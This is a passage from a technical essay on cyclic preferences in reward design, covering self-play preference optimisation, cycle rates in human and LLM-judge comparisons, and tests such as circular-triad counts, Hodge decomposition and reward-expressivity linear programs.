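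Wang and colleagues' experiments leave the same question open. They trained Gemma-2B, another small model, to give safer answers, and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with the initial model's. The model trained with MPO won 52 per cent of comparisons after one round of self-play and 80 per cent after three. Keeping the reference fixed gave significantly worse results. But they chose safety because it is a single, clearly defined goal, which is less likely to produce cycles than a mixture of several goals.

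### Looking one step ahead

An extragradient method takes a trial step, calculates the margins over the trial policy, and then uses those margins to update the policy it started from. This approximates the margins over the policy that the update will reach, and takes little compute.

On the dice, with η = 1, equal probabilities and no penalty, the ordinary update raised the divergence from 0.0885 to 0.0903. The trial step gives the same policy as that update, with probabilities of 36, 31 and 33 per cent. Against that policy, A's margin is slightly smaller than before and C's is now positive. Applying these margins to the original probabilities lowers the divergence to 0.0867. For small steps, this moves the policy inward about as far as the ordinary update moves it outward.

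Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, combine this idea with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. With exact win rates, the last iterate converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the penalised game. To approximate the original game with an optimality gap of at most ε among n options, they use a uniform reference and set the penalty β = ε/(4 ln n). For the three dice and a gap of 0.01, β is about 0.002. The number of updates grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

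Random errors in the estimated win rates don't change the speed of convergence, but they keep the policy from reaching the equilibrium. The bound on the remaining divergence is proportional to the variance of the errors divided by β, so the comparisons must be very accurate when the penalty is very small. The guarantee for the original game was proved only for win rates without errors. Each update also requires two sets of comparisons, one for the trial step and one for the real step.

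Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with EGPO and several other methods, and used a preference model to judge the answers. EGPO's best version beat the reference model in 77 per cent of comparisons. Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues proposed for the penalised game, did so in 73 per cent, and MPO in 72 per cent. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat MPO only 51 to 53 per cent of the time.

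MPO beat the reference model slightly less often than Nash-MD did, yet it won about 53 per cent of its direct comparisons with Nash-MD. Zhou and colleagues call this non-transitive behaviour. A single score for each model could not reproduce all three win rates exactly, but the preferences do not form a cycle, because MPO beat both Nash-MD and the reference model.

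## How common are cycles in real preference data?

Published rates of cycles range from less than 1 per cent to almost 90 per cent. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count, and some of the cycles would disappear with repeated comparisons. For choosing a policy, a cycle is real if A would still beat B, B beat C and C beat A after any number of repeats, as with the three dice.

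### How often chance produces a cycle

A judge who can't tell three options apart and tosses a coin for each pair will produce a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, one in each direction.

Voters who rank three options at random produce fewer cycles, because each ballot is in a consistent order. A voter who puts A over B and B over C can't also put C over A. Three such voters produce a majority cycle one time in 18, or 5.6 per cent. For a very large electorate, the chance is

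1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3),

or about 8.8 per cent. Both figures assume that every voter is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* instead treats every division of the population among the six rankings as equally likely, and finds a cycle in about 6 per cent of them.

A judge who has a real score for every option can also produce a cycle by mistake. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, with win rates of 73, 73 and 88 per cent, asking once about each pair gives a cycle 13 per cent of the time. Rolling each pair of dice once gives a cycle 29 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 25 per cent for coin tosses.

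Repeating the comparisons separates these cases. If each pair met 1,001 times and the majority decided the result, the dice would almost always show their cycle and the judge with scores almost never would. The guessing judge would still show one a quarter of the time, because one option in each pair would always win more games by luck. When options are nearly equal, removing a false cycle can take a great many repeats.

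### One person's choices

Tversky's experiments are the best-known evidence of cycles in individual people's preferences. The selected students chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, and Tversky checked whether each student's majority choices formed a cycle. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that such a cycle does not show that the student ever held cyclic preferences. A student whose ranking of the five gambles changes between choices can produce a majority cycle even if each ranking is transitive, for the same reason that Condorcet's three voters do.

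This explanation is partly testable. Tversky's cycle has five steps, and any single ranking of the gambles agrees with at most four of them, so the rates at which a student chooses in line with each step can add up to at most 4, however often the student's ranking changes. For the student described earlier, the rates add up to somewhere between 3.85 and 4.25. With 20 trials per pair, a small excess over 4 could easily be due to chance. The win rates around the dice's cycle add up to 1.86, which is below the limit of 2 for three options.

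Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalyzed data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Many of the results were consistent with preferences that vary but are always transitive. This doesn't rule out cyclic preferences in people. Someone who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the wrong option a third of the time, would have three win rates of 2/3. These add up to 2, which is the most that varying transitive preferences allow.

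Psychologists care which explanation is right, but a cycle in the win rates causes the same problems for an engineer fitting a reward either way.

### Groups of people

Cycles do occur in real electorates. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* cites a case that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard documented in 2001, among Danish voters. Its own contribution is a proof that a group of three or more labelers almost certainly has a cycle somewhere if there are enough responses to compare. Each labeler independently ranks n responses at random, and the chance of at least one majority cycle is then at least

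1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The chance of at least one cycle rises fast because more responses make more groups of three that could be cycles. Thirty responses, for example, can be split into ten separate groups. With three labelers, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of being a cycle, so the chance that at least one of the ten is a cycle is 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44 per cent. With 300 responses, there are 100 such groups and the chance is 99.7 per cent. The share of triples that form cycles stays at 1 in 18 however many responses there are.

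Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so the paper proves a similar bound for the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The bound requires the weights to stay between two fixed limits, and its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

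In the Luce model, the probability that a labeler ranks one response above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so a scalar reward fits the underlying population perfectly. The cycles appear because a few labelers rank many responses, some of which have almost equal weights. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, the chance of a cycle goes to zero as the number of labelers grows.

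The three labelers' cycle is real if they are the whole group whose preferences count, but it is sampling noise if they are a sample from a larger public. Under the paper's own assumptions, its conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences follows only if the labelers are the whole group.

Under the same assumptions, the paper also estimates how the chance that a best response (a Condorcet winner) exists falls as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labelers, it falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely. With a larger fixed number of labelers, it falls faster, at a rate close to 1/n.

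### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of people to decide which of two answers is better. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three such models on long answers to questions. They asked each model about every pair three times and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3 per cent. The paper does not report how many triples these rates are based on, so it is hard to know how precise they are.

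Asking three times removes some random variation, but not a bias towards the answer shown first. When the answers swapped places, agreement with human choices fell by about two percentage points for the two judges with the higher rates, but not for the third. All three judges agreed with people 68 or 69 per cent of the time, so judges that differ a lot in consistency can be about equally accurate.

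*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) controlled more carefully for the order in which answers were shown. LLM judges compared chatbots' answers to 805 instructions. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, averaged the judge's probabilities, and counted averages from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent as ties. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, violated transitivity on 3.98 per cent of instructions when the three chatbots differed greatly in quality, and on 8.45 per cent when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, did so on 21 to 23 per cent whichever chatbots it compared.

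Most of these violations are not cycles. If each comparison can end in a win, a tie or a loss, the three comparisons among A, B and C have 27 possible outcomes. Thirteen of these are proper orderings and 14 are violations, but only two of the violations are cycles of three wins. (Two of the 14 patterns that Xu and colleagues print are proper orderings, which looks like a misprint.) In a common kind of violation, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

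A consistent judge can produce that pattern. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers A to B, and B to C, with probability 52 per cent each. Both count as ties. The judge then prefers A to C with probability 54 per cent, which counts as a win. Here the researchers' rule for ties, rather than the judge, ignores small differences, which is the same kind of mistake the employer made with IQ.

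Without that rule, GPT-4-Turbo's rates fall to between 0.25 and 2.86 per cent, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's to between 0.25 and 1.99 per cent.

Presentation order explains most of the cycles that remain. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if it reads A before B, B before C and C before A. With the closely matched chatbots, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 588 of the 805 instructions, and 22 of the 23 remaining cycles came from those 588.

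Swapping the order of the two answers changed a verdict by GPT-3.5-Turbo on more than 96 per cent of instructions. Averaging the two orders left many pairs close to 50 per cent, which is why its rate of cycles was high with the rule for ties and low without it. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, settled the near-ties. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so the low rate is not evidence of good judgment.

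The prompt also affects the number of violations. When GPT-4-Turbo had to reason in writing before giving its verdict, it became less sensitive to order, but violations rose from 68 to 153 of the 805 instructions. They rose to 193 when the prompt also included a checklist and allowed ties.

A chatbot is a policy, so a designer choosing between chatbots cares about average results over many instructions. Using these averages, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycle among any three of 20 chatbots. A cycle appeared when they replaced their careful averaging with a single verdict per pair, in random order. Even without a cycle, a scalar reward did not fit the averages exactly. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, won 50 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so a scalar reward would rate the two equally and predict the same win rate for both against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o won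 68 per cent of those comparisons and GPT-4-Turbo won 72 per cent.

### Ranking people in need

In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), three small open models decided which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. Each of the four populations had between 325 and 698 cases, and the models compared 40 per cent of all possible pairs. Converting the paper's consistency score gives a cycle rate of between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of triples. Llama-3-8B had the lowest rate in every population.

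Near-ties alone could explain the cycles among the emergency patients. Nurses had put 55 per cent of the patients in the third of five levels of urgency and 33 per cent in the second, so about one triple in five contains three patients at the same level. A judge that always correctly ranked patients at different levels, but guessed between patients at the same level, would produce cycles in about 5 per cent of triples. The three models produced cycles in 2.5 to 4.5 per cent.

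Pokharel and colleagues also found that the rate stayed the same as the number of cases grew. The expected rate could not have changed, because the smaller groups were random subsets of the full one, and drawing a random triple from a random subset is the same as drawing one from the full group. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths, the rate should fall as cases are added. But their test can't support their conclusion that the models' errors have a different structure.

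Cycles also harmed the final ranking less than one might expect. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate of cycles in three of the four populations, yet its rankings were the most consistent between two separate runs. With hundreds of cases, each one is compared so many times that a few contradictions hardly change its rank.

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well have different rates. *ELSPR* (2025) treats non-transitive preferences as faults and filters them out of the data used to train judges. This makes sense if they come from order effects and near-ties, but not if they reflect real disagreement.

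### When metrics vote

The cycles in one benchmark study are harder to dismiss. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It counted each performance metric as a vote for the model that did better on it. On formal logic, three models had these results.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
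|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 is more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gives shorter answers. Qwen1.5 is more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 is faster than GPT-4 and gives shorter answers. The rule of "better on two features out of three" therefore produces a cycle again, this time with real measurements.

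Gordienko and colleagues found such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but a subject counted if any three of the six metrics produced a cycle among any three of the 22 models. There are 1,540 triples of models and 20 triples of metrics, so each subject had about 30,000 chances to show a cycle.

Another test used the same 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics for every subject, all fixed in advance. Majority voting gave a transitive ranking in 93.65 per cent of the 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64 per cent when each metric's ranking was random. The figure is high partly because four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy and nearly always agreed. With only one version of accuracy, plus time and length, 19 per cent of cases were not transitive.

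The failure rate also rose with the number of models in the set. With three metrics, it rose from 1.7 per cent for three models to 20 per cent for nine. For random rankings, it rose from 5.6 to 86 per cent.

Some of these failures are noise. When Gordienko and colleagues resampled the exam questions, rankings that had been transitive became intransitive in 5.6 per cent of samples on average. But the trade-off between accuracy, speed and length is real, and adding questions would not remove it.

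Even when preferences contain a cycle, one option often still beats all the others. A further test compared seven classifiers on accuracy and two kinds of running time, using 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning tasks. Only 40 datasets gave a transitive ranking, but on 61 one classifier beat all the others, which is enough for a designer who only needs the best one.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

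Each study has its own definition of a failure, so random verdicts would give each one a different rate.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Measured rate | Rate for random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | Third verdict contradicts the first two | 4.7–15.3% | 25% or 50% |
| Xu and colleagues, with ties | Any results that are not a proper ordering | 4.0–22.9% | 52% |
| Xu and colleagues, without ties | A cycle of three | 0.2–2.9% | 25% |
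| Pokharel and colleagues | A cycle of three | 1.8–5.2% | 25% |
| Gordienko and colleagues, fixed sets | No transitive ranking of the whole set | 6.3% | 33% |

The 52 per cent figure assumes that wins, ties and losses are equally likely. The first row is uncertain because Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable when its first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, as when B beats both A and C. Random verdicts would violate transitivity a quarter of the time if the total includes these triples, and half the time if it excludes them.

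Dividing each measured rate by its random rate would not make the rates comparable either, because they also depend on how close the options are in quality. A judge can have a low cycle rate when comparing a good, a mediocre and a terrible answer, but will have a higher one when comparing three good answers. Close comparisons matter most in training because a policy's answers tend to become more alike in quality as it improves, so the judge has to compare more of the near-ties that produce false cycles.

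## How can one test whether an objective is well posed?

Cycle rates from other people's data are little help in judging a particular objective, so a designer has to test that objective directly. The easiest tests use comparisons the designer already has. Harder ones involve training opponents or knowing exactly how the environment works. A designer will usually need several tests, since an objective with no cycles can still have no best policy.

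### Draw a graph of wins

The test starts with a graph that has a point for each policy and an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. The points should be policies rather than outcomes, because the three dice form a cycle even though the numbers on them do not.

The next step is to find the groups of policies whose members can all reach one another by following the arrows. Standard algorithms do this quickly even for large graphs. Every group with more than one member contains a cycle. If every pair of policies has been compared and no pair has tied, the groups can be ranked so that every policy in a higher group beats every policy in a lower one. The top group is the Smith set. If it has only one member, that policy is a Condorcet winner.

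The number of rivals that each policy beats is enough to find these groups by hand. Sort the n policies by that number. The top k beat all the others exactly when their wins add up to

k(k − 1)/2 + k(n − k).

The first term counts the contests within the top k, and the second counts the contests between the top k and the rest. Suppose we add a die that always rolls 7. It beats the other three dice, and the formula also gives 3 for k = 1 and n = 4, so the new die forms a top group by itself.

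To measure how cyclic the whole graph is, count the circular triads, which are sets of three policies that form a cycle. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a formula for this in 1940. Unless three policies form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. A policy that beats s rivals plays that role in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the circular triads:

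n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

For the three dice this is 1 − 0 = 1, and with the fourth die it is 4 − 3 = 1.

The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest number possible, which is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. The coefficient is 0 for the three dice and 0.5 for the four, even though the set of four has an obvious best choice. For large n, at most about a quarter of all triples can be circular, and coin tosses produce circular triads at the same rate, so a coefficient near zero can come from a judge with extremely cyclic preferences or from one who is guessing. The three language models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients had coefficients between about 0.79 and 0.93.

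The count does not require comparing every pair. Pokharel and colleagues used only triples in which the model had compared all three pairs. With 40 per cent of pairs compared, 6.4 per cent (0.4³) of the triples remain, which is still about 363,000 in their smallest population, which had 325 cases. The estimate is unbiased if the engineer picks pairs at random, but it will be too high if most comparisons are between closely matched cases.

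A judge who used a new random ranking for every run would score a perfect 1, because each ranking is internally consistent. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the whole procedure and checking whether the final rankings agree, although neither check detects a fixed bias in the judge.

Counting circular triads can also miss a cycle when some pairs of policies haven't been compared. If every pair has been compared, any long cycle contains a circular triad, because the result between its first and third members always closes a shorter cycle. Without that result, there may be no triad. For example, if six policies form a ring in which each beats the next, and no other pairs have been compared, there are no circular triads.

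### Separate the scores from the cycle

A graph of wins treats a 51 per cent win rate the same as a 99 per cent one. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, take the size of each win into account. One measure they suggest is the log-odds, ln(P(x, y)/P(y, x)), which is zero for an even match. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of x over y equal r(x) − r(y).

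Their method finds the scores whose differences best fit the observed log-odds by least squares. The residual is the cyclic part. If all pairs are equally common, each option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting itself as zero. Die A has log-odds of 0.82 over B and −0.34 over C, so its score is (0.82 − 0.34 + 0)/3 = 0.16. C scores 0 and B scores −0.16, close to the Bradley–Terry scores fitted earlier.

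| Pair | Log-odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| B over C | 0.34 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| C over A | 0.34 | −0.16 | 0.50 |

Score differences sum to zero around the loop, but the log-odds sum to 1.49. The best fit spreads this excess evenly over the three pairs, and this is the cyclic part. The squared log-odds total 0.90, which equals the sum of the squares of the fitted score differences and the cyclic part. The cyclic part contributes 0.74, or about 83 per cent.

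This is a simple case of the Hodge decomposition, an idea from geometry. Jiang and colleagues compare the sum around a loop to currency trading. If a trader can change dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars at a profit, no set of currency prices is consistent with the exchange rates. The logarithms of the rates around the loop then have a nonzero sum, as do the dice's log-odds.

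When some pairs have not been compared, the method splits the cyclic part further into inconsistencies within triangles and "harmonic" ones that appear only around longer loops. The ring of six is entirely harmonic. Jiang and colleagues give the example of food critics whose combined preferences may form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Most of the inconsistency is then within triangles. The ranking of the two groups is reliable, although the order within each group is not.

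They call the size of the unexplained part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a fourth policy loses to each of the three dice 99 per cent of the time. Adding it to the data cuts the cyclic share from 83 to about 1 per cent, because the large, predictable wins over the fourth policy make up most of the total, but choosing among the dice is no easier. A designer should therefore repeat the calculation with only the strongest few policies.

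A large cyclic part doesn't prove that there is a cycle, either. In an earlier example, A won 60 per cent of its comparisons with both B and C, and B won 88 per cent of its comparisons with C. The cyclic part makes up 31 per cent of the total, yet A beats both rivals. The scores are 0.53 for B, 0.27 for A and −0.80 for C, so they wrongly put B first. A cycle appears only where the cyclic part outweighs the scores on every pair around a loop.

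Log-odds are infinite when one side always wins. The preference margin stays finite, and for the dice it gives almost the same cyclic share, 84 per cent.

A designer who must produce a single ranking anyway can check how firmly the data support it. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) find the most likely order for a class of log-odds tables that includes every three-option table. They also measure how much less likely the second-best order is. For the dice, the orders ABC and CAB tie for most likely, so the data don't settle even which option ranks first.

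### Check whether the misfit is more than noise

Real comparisons never fit a set of scores exactly, so the cyclic part is always above zero. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, provide a way to tell whether it is larger than chance would produce. They designed the test for comparisons with numerical results, such as the points by which one team beats another. It fits scores by least squares and calculates

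R = Σ n(x, y) · [average result of x against y − (score of x − score of y)]²,

where n(x, y) is the number of comparisons between x and y. A computer then simulates the values that R would take if scores explained everything except random error, and the test rejects the scores if the real R is larger than 95 per cent of them.

Suppose each pair of dice plays 36 times, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, and the results match the true probabilities exactly. The average results are then 14/36, 6/36 and 6/36, and R is 6.3. Noise alone would exceed about 3.6 only one time in 20, so the test rejects the scores. (Real results would vary, and the test would miss the problem in about a quarter of such experiments.)

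But these games do not establish a cycle. B beat C only 21 to 15, and a fair coin gives at least 21 heads in 36 tosses about one time in five. To establish a cycle, a designer has to show that each of the three dice beats the next by more than chance would explain. If the designer names the direction of the cycle in advance, roughly 290 games per pair give an 80 per cent chance of passing all three tests. Misfit is much easier to detect because it depends on the sum around the loop, and A's large win over B contributes most of that sum.

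Singh and Davidov make the same distinction, writing that a poor fit makes intransitive preferences likely but not certain, since the scores may still outweigh the cyclic part. Other problems could also cause a poor fit. The test assumes independent errors, so it might reject the scores when there is no cycle if results depend on something the model leaves out, such as home advantage or the order in which a judge reads two answers.

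The test is far more sensitive than counting triads. In a simulation with 30 options, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cycles, it detected the problem 82 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the Kendall–Smith count, barely above that count's 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Thirty options form 4,060 triples, so chance cycles can easily hide a few real ones.

A test can also miss cycles when most pairs have few comparisons. In another simulation, most pairs had at most five comparisons, and the cycles were among the few pairs that had more. Counting only the misfit on pairs with at least ten comparisons raised detection from 28 to 97 per cent.

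The test is useless when the compared pairs contain no loop. If nobody has compared A with C, scores can reproduce the other two results perfectly, so R is zero whatever the missing result would be. A designer who plans to use this test should collect comparisons that form many loops.

Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of NBA basketball. It rejected the scores in every season, usually by a wide margin. But a team linked to cycles in one season had only a 51 per cent chance of being linked to them in the next, compared with 39 per cent for other teams. A designer might similarly check whether a cycle among policies reappears in new comparisons.

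Human feedback usually records only which option won, and Singh and Davidov say there is still no fully satisfactory version for such data. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) offers a Bayesian alternative that adds a cyclic part to the Bradley–Terry log-odds. The model keeps most of this part close to zero unless the data support larger values. It produces many plausible sets of win rates, and the share of these sets that meet a given condition estimates the probability that the real preferences meet it.

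They check three conditions. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time.

| Condition | How often x must beat z | Dice | Example with 60, 60 and 88 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least half the time | Fails | Holds |
| Moderate | At least as often as in the closer of the two contests | Fails | Holds |
| Strong | At least as often as in the more one-sided contest | Fails | Fails |

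The Bradley–Terry model requires the strong condition, but a consistent ranking requires only the weak one. If only the strong condition fails, a designer can keep the ranking but should discard the fitted scores.

### Solve the game between policies

The previous tests examine the preferences as a whole. One can also test whether any single policy is unbeaten by making a table of margins between policies and looking for a row with no negative entries. This is equivalent to looking for a policy with an optimality gap of zero. None of the three dice passes this test.

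The designer can then find a minimax winner by linear programming. If the only solution is a mixture, as it is for the dice, no single policy is unbeaten. The designer needs to check that the mixture is the only solution, because when two policies tie and beat everything else, the program may return a mixture of them even though either one alone is also a solution.

Small errors in the table rarely matter, because if no margin is wrong by more than ε, no gap is wrong by more than ε either. The smallest gap among the dice is 6/36, which corresponds to an error of about eight percentage points in a win rate. If every estimated win rate is off by less than that, the conclusion that every die loses to another still holds.

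Real problems usually have too many policies to list in a table. If the problem is finite and its probabilities are known, the linear program for Markov decision contests finds an optimal random policy without listing the others. Otherwise, the designer can train an opponent against a particular policy, as Colaço Carr and colleagues did in their 2026 paper.

If the opponent wins more than half its games, the policy can be beaten, but an opponent that fails to do so may be too weak. A designer who trains 20 opponents and keeps the most successful one should test it again on new games, because the best of 20 results is partly luck.

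These methods test one policy at a time. To show that every policy loses, a designer needs the full table or an exact solution. Even an exact solution applies only to the policies the agent can choose. A zero gap does not show that the solution is stable or that the preferences are sensible.

### Ask whether any reward would do

A designer who knows which behaviour is acceptable but not how to reward it can ask whether a suitable reward exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an exact test for finite environments with known probabilities. The test does not cover rewards that depend on earlier steps.

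The designer lists the acceptable deterministic policies. The test then calculates how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's value, which is therefore linear in the unknown rewards. All acceptable policies must have equal values, and every other policy must be worse by at least ε. These requirements are also linear, so a linear program can find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. The rewards need fixed limits, since otherwise doubling them would double ε. If the largest ε is zero, no reward function meets the requirements.

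The program only has to compare acceptable policies with their neighbours, which are the policies outside the acceptable set that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With two actions in each of 20 states, each acceptable policy has at most 20 neighbours. These comparisons are enough because any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state at a time. The neighbours are all worse than the acceptable policies, so a series of improvements that starts inside the set cannot leave it, and the set must contain an optimal policy. A series that starts outside must enter the set through a neighbour. Every acceptable policy is better than that neighbour, and so is also better than the policy where the series started.

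One task that no such reward can express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going left is acceptable, and so is always going right, up or down, but changing direction is not. The difficulty is already present with two states and two directions. Suppose the agent visits both states equally often whatever it does, and write V(L, R) for the value of going left in the first state and right in the second. Each choice adds its own reward to the total, so

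V(L, L) + V(R, R) = V(L, R) + V(R, L).

The two acceptable policies on the left cannot both be better than the two unacceptable ones on the right. Solving the linear program would give a largest ε of zero.

A less strict version of the test lets the acceptable policies have different values, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Suppose every policy in the two-state example is acceptable except going right in both states. If the three acceptable policies had equal values, the equation would give the fourth the same value, so this objective fails the strict test. It passes the less strict one because a reward of 1 for each left and 0 for each right gives the acceptable policies values of 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one a value of 0.

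Failures of this kind also occur outside invented examples. The paper tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

An objective can fail the test and still be well posed. The same-direction task, for example, has four acceptable policies and no cycle. The designer can add the previous direction to the state and reward the agent for repeating it. A task can also fail for a trivial reason, when an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches.

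The test can also take a ranking of policies instead of a list of acceptable ones. A ranking that contains a cycle always fails.

A successful test result applies only to the environment the designer described. The paper proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. When the agent may face several environments, the designer should put the requirements for all of them into one linear program.

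### Look for missing optima and abandoned plans

One way to test whether a best policy exists is to impose an artificial limit and then relax it. In the tax office example, suppose the office must audit at least 10 per cent of returns, then 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent. The best audit rate is always the lowest one allowed. This is a warning sign, though a solution at the limit is often harmless. The designer should then evaluate the policy that these rates approach, which here is to audit no returns and is the worst policy of all.

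A sudden jump at the limit is a problem only when the limiting policy is worse than the policies that approach it. The 2023 paper by Colaço Carr and colleagues has an objective under which any risk of disaster is unacceptable. That objective also has a jump, but its limiting policy, which carries no risk, is better than the policies that approach it.

The same method detects values that grow without bound. For the agent that earns a point per lap and collects its points on leaving, limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 laps give best values of 10, 100 and 1,000. Discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 can reveal the same problem, because the best number of laps keeps rising as the discount factor approaches 1. No finite series of trials can prove that no best policy exists, but if the solution changes every time the limit does, that is a good reason to look for a proof.

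A separate check is whether the agent will later want to abandon its plan. One can find the plan that is best at the start, then apply the same objective again in each situation the agent might reach to see whether that plan is still best. The game with the coin and the button fails this check, and so do the dice, whose best plan sometimes has the agent throw C in a state where it could throw B.

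When preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, checking single changes of action is enough to show that a policy is the best. Without consistency, a policy can pass this check and still not be the best. For the agent that wants a high average total with low variance, the policy of always adding 1 passes because adding 1 is the better choice after either first payment, but a different policy scores higher when judged from the start. A designer should therefore first test the objective for consistency by taking pairs of policies, mixing both with the same third policy, and seeing whether the preference between them reverses, since a single reversal shows that the check is unreliable.

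### Watch for signs during training

Some problems appear only during training. A developer can save a copy of the policy at regular intervals and make all the copies play one another. If the policy improves steadily, each version beats all the earlier ones. When the preferences form a cycle, a new version may beat the one just before it but lose to older ones.

The agent that always switched to the best response among the three dice shows this. Its average results against its earlier versions over a full cycle are as follows.

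| Opponent | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Version from one round earlier | 62% |
| Version from two rounds earlier | 38% |
| Version from three rounds earlier | 50% |

A loss to one old version does not by itself show a cycle, because training may have made the policy worse. The evidence is much stronger if each later version, up to and including the current one, beat the one before it. Those wins and the loss then form a cycle among the saved policies, and the developer can apply the graph, the log-odds and the test for misfit to these policies.

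Another sign of an ill-posed objective is that a random mixture of saved versions is harder to beat than any single version. No scalar reward can explain this, because under a scalar reward the mixture's optimality gap is the average of its members' gaps, which can't be smaller than the smallest of them. Each of the three dice has a gap of at least 0.17, but choosing among them with equal probability has a gap of only 0.07.

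Back-and-forth movement is weaker evidence, but repeating the run with smaller steps makes it easier to interpret. Oscillation caused by large steps should die out, while a policy following a cycle will usually keep circling, but more slowly.

Preferences can contain a cycle even when training is stable, because a fixed reward model or a penalty for leaving a reference policy can stop the policy from cycling. To test for this, the developer can train a new opponent against the final policy, using the original preferences without the reward model or the penalty.

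## What does a cycle say about how the reward was designed?

Once a test has found a cycle, the designer still has to work out where it came from, because different causes need different repairs.

| Cause of the cycle | Repair | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison ignores how much an option wins by | Give each outcome a value | What each outcome is worth |
| The data mix several people's judgments | Fit a separate reward for each person or group | Whose reward counts when everyone gets the same answer |
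| A rule combines several features | Set a rate of exchange between the features | The rate |
| The judge makes random errors | Repeat the comparisons or filter them | How much error to accept |

### Putting back what the comparison left out

The dice form a cycle because every win counts as 1. If each win counts by its margin instead, the cycle disappears, because all three dice have the same average roll.

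A reward that only partly accounts for the size of a win can still produce a cycle. Suppose a win counts as the square root of its size, so that winning by four points counts twice as much as winning by one. A still beats B by 8.6/36 on average, B still beats C by 2.8/36, and C still beats A by 2.8/36. If a win instead counts as its size to the power 1.5, the cycle reverses, so B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. To guarantee that no cycle occurs, the designer has to give each roll its own value and use the difference between the two values as the margin.

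Which die is best then depends on the values chosen. If each roll is worth its square, C is best, with an average of 14.5 against 13.5 for the other two. If each roll is worth its square root, B is best. Both choices keep the six numbers in the same order, so the comparisons don't determine which to use.

Pooled feedback leaves out who made each judgment. With that information, an engineer can fit a separate reward to each of Condorcet's three voters. Suppose a first choice is worth 2 points, a second 1 and a third 0. If the agent can also answer each voter separately, all three get their first choice, worth 2 points each. If they must all accept the same candidate, they average 1 point whichever candidate it is, so separate rewards do not settle the choice.

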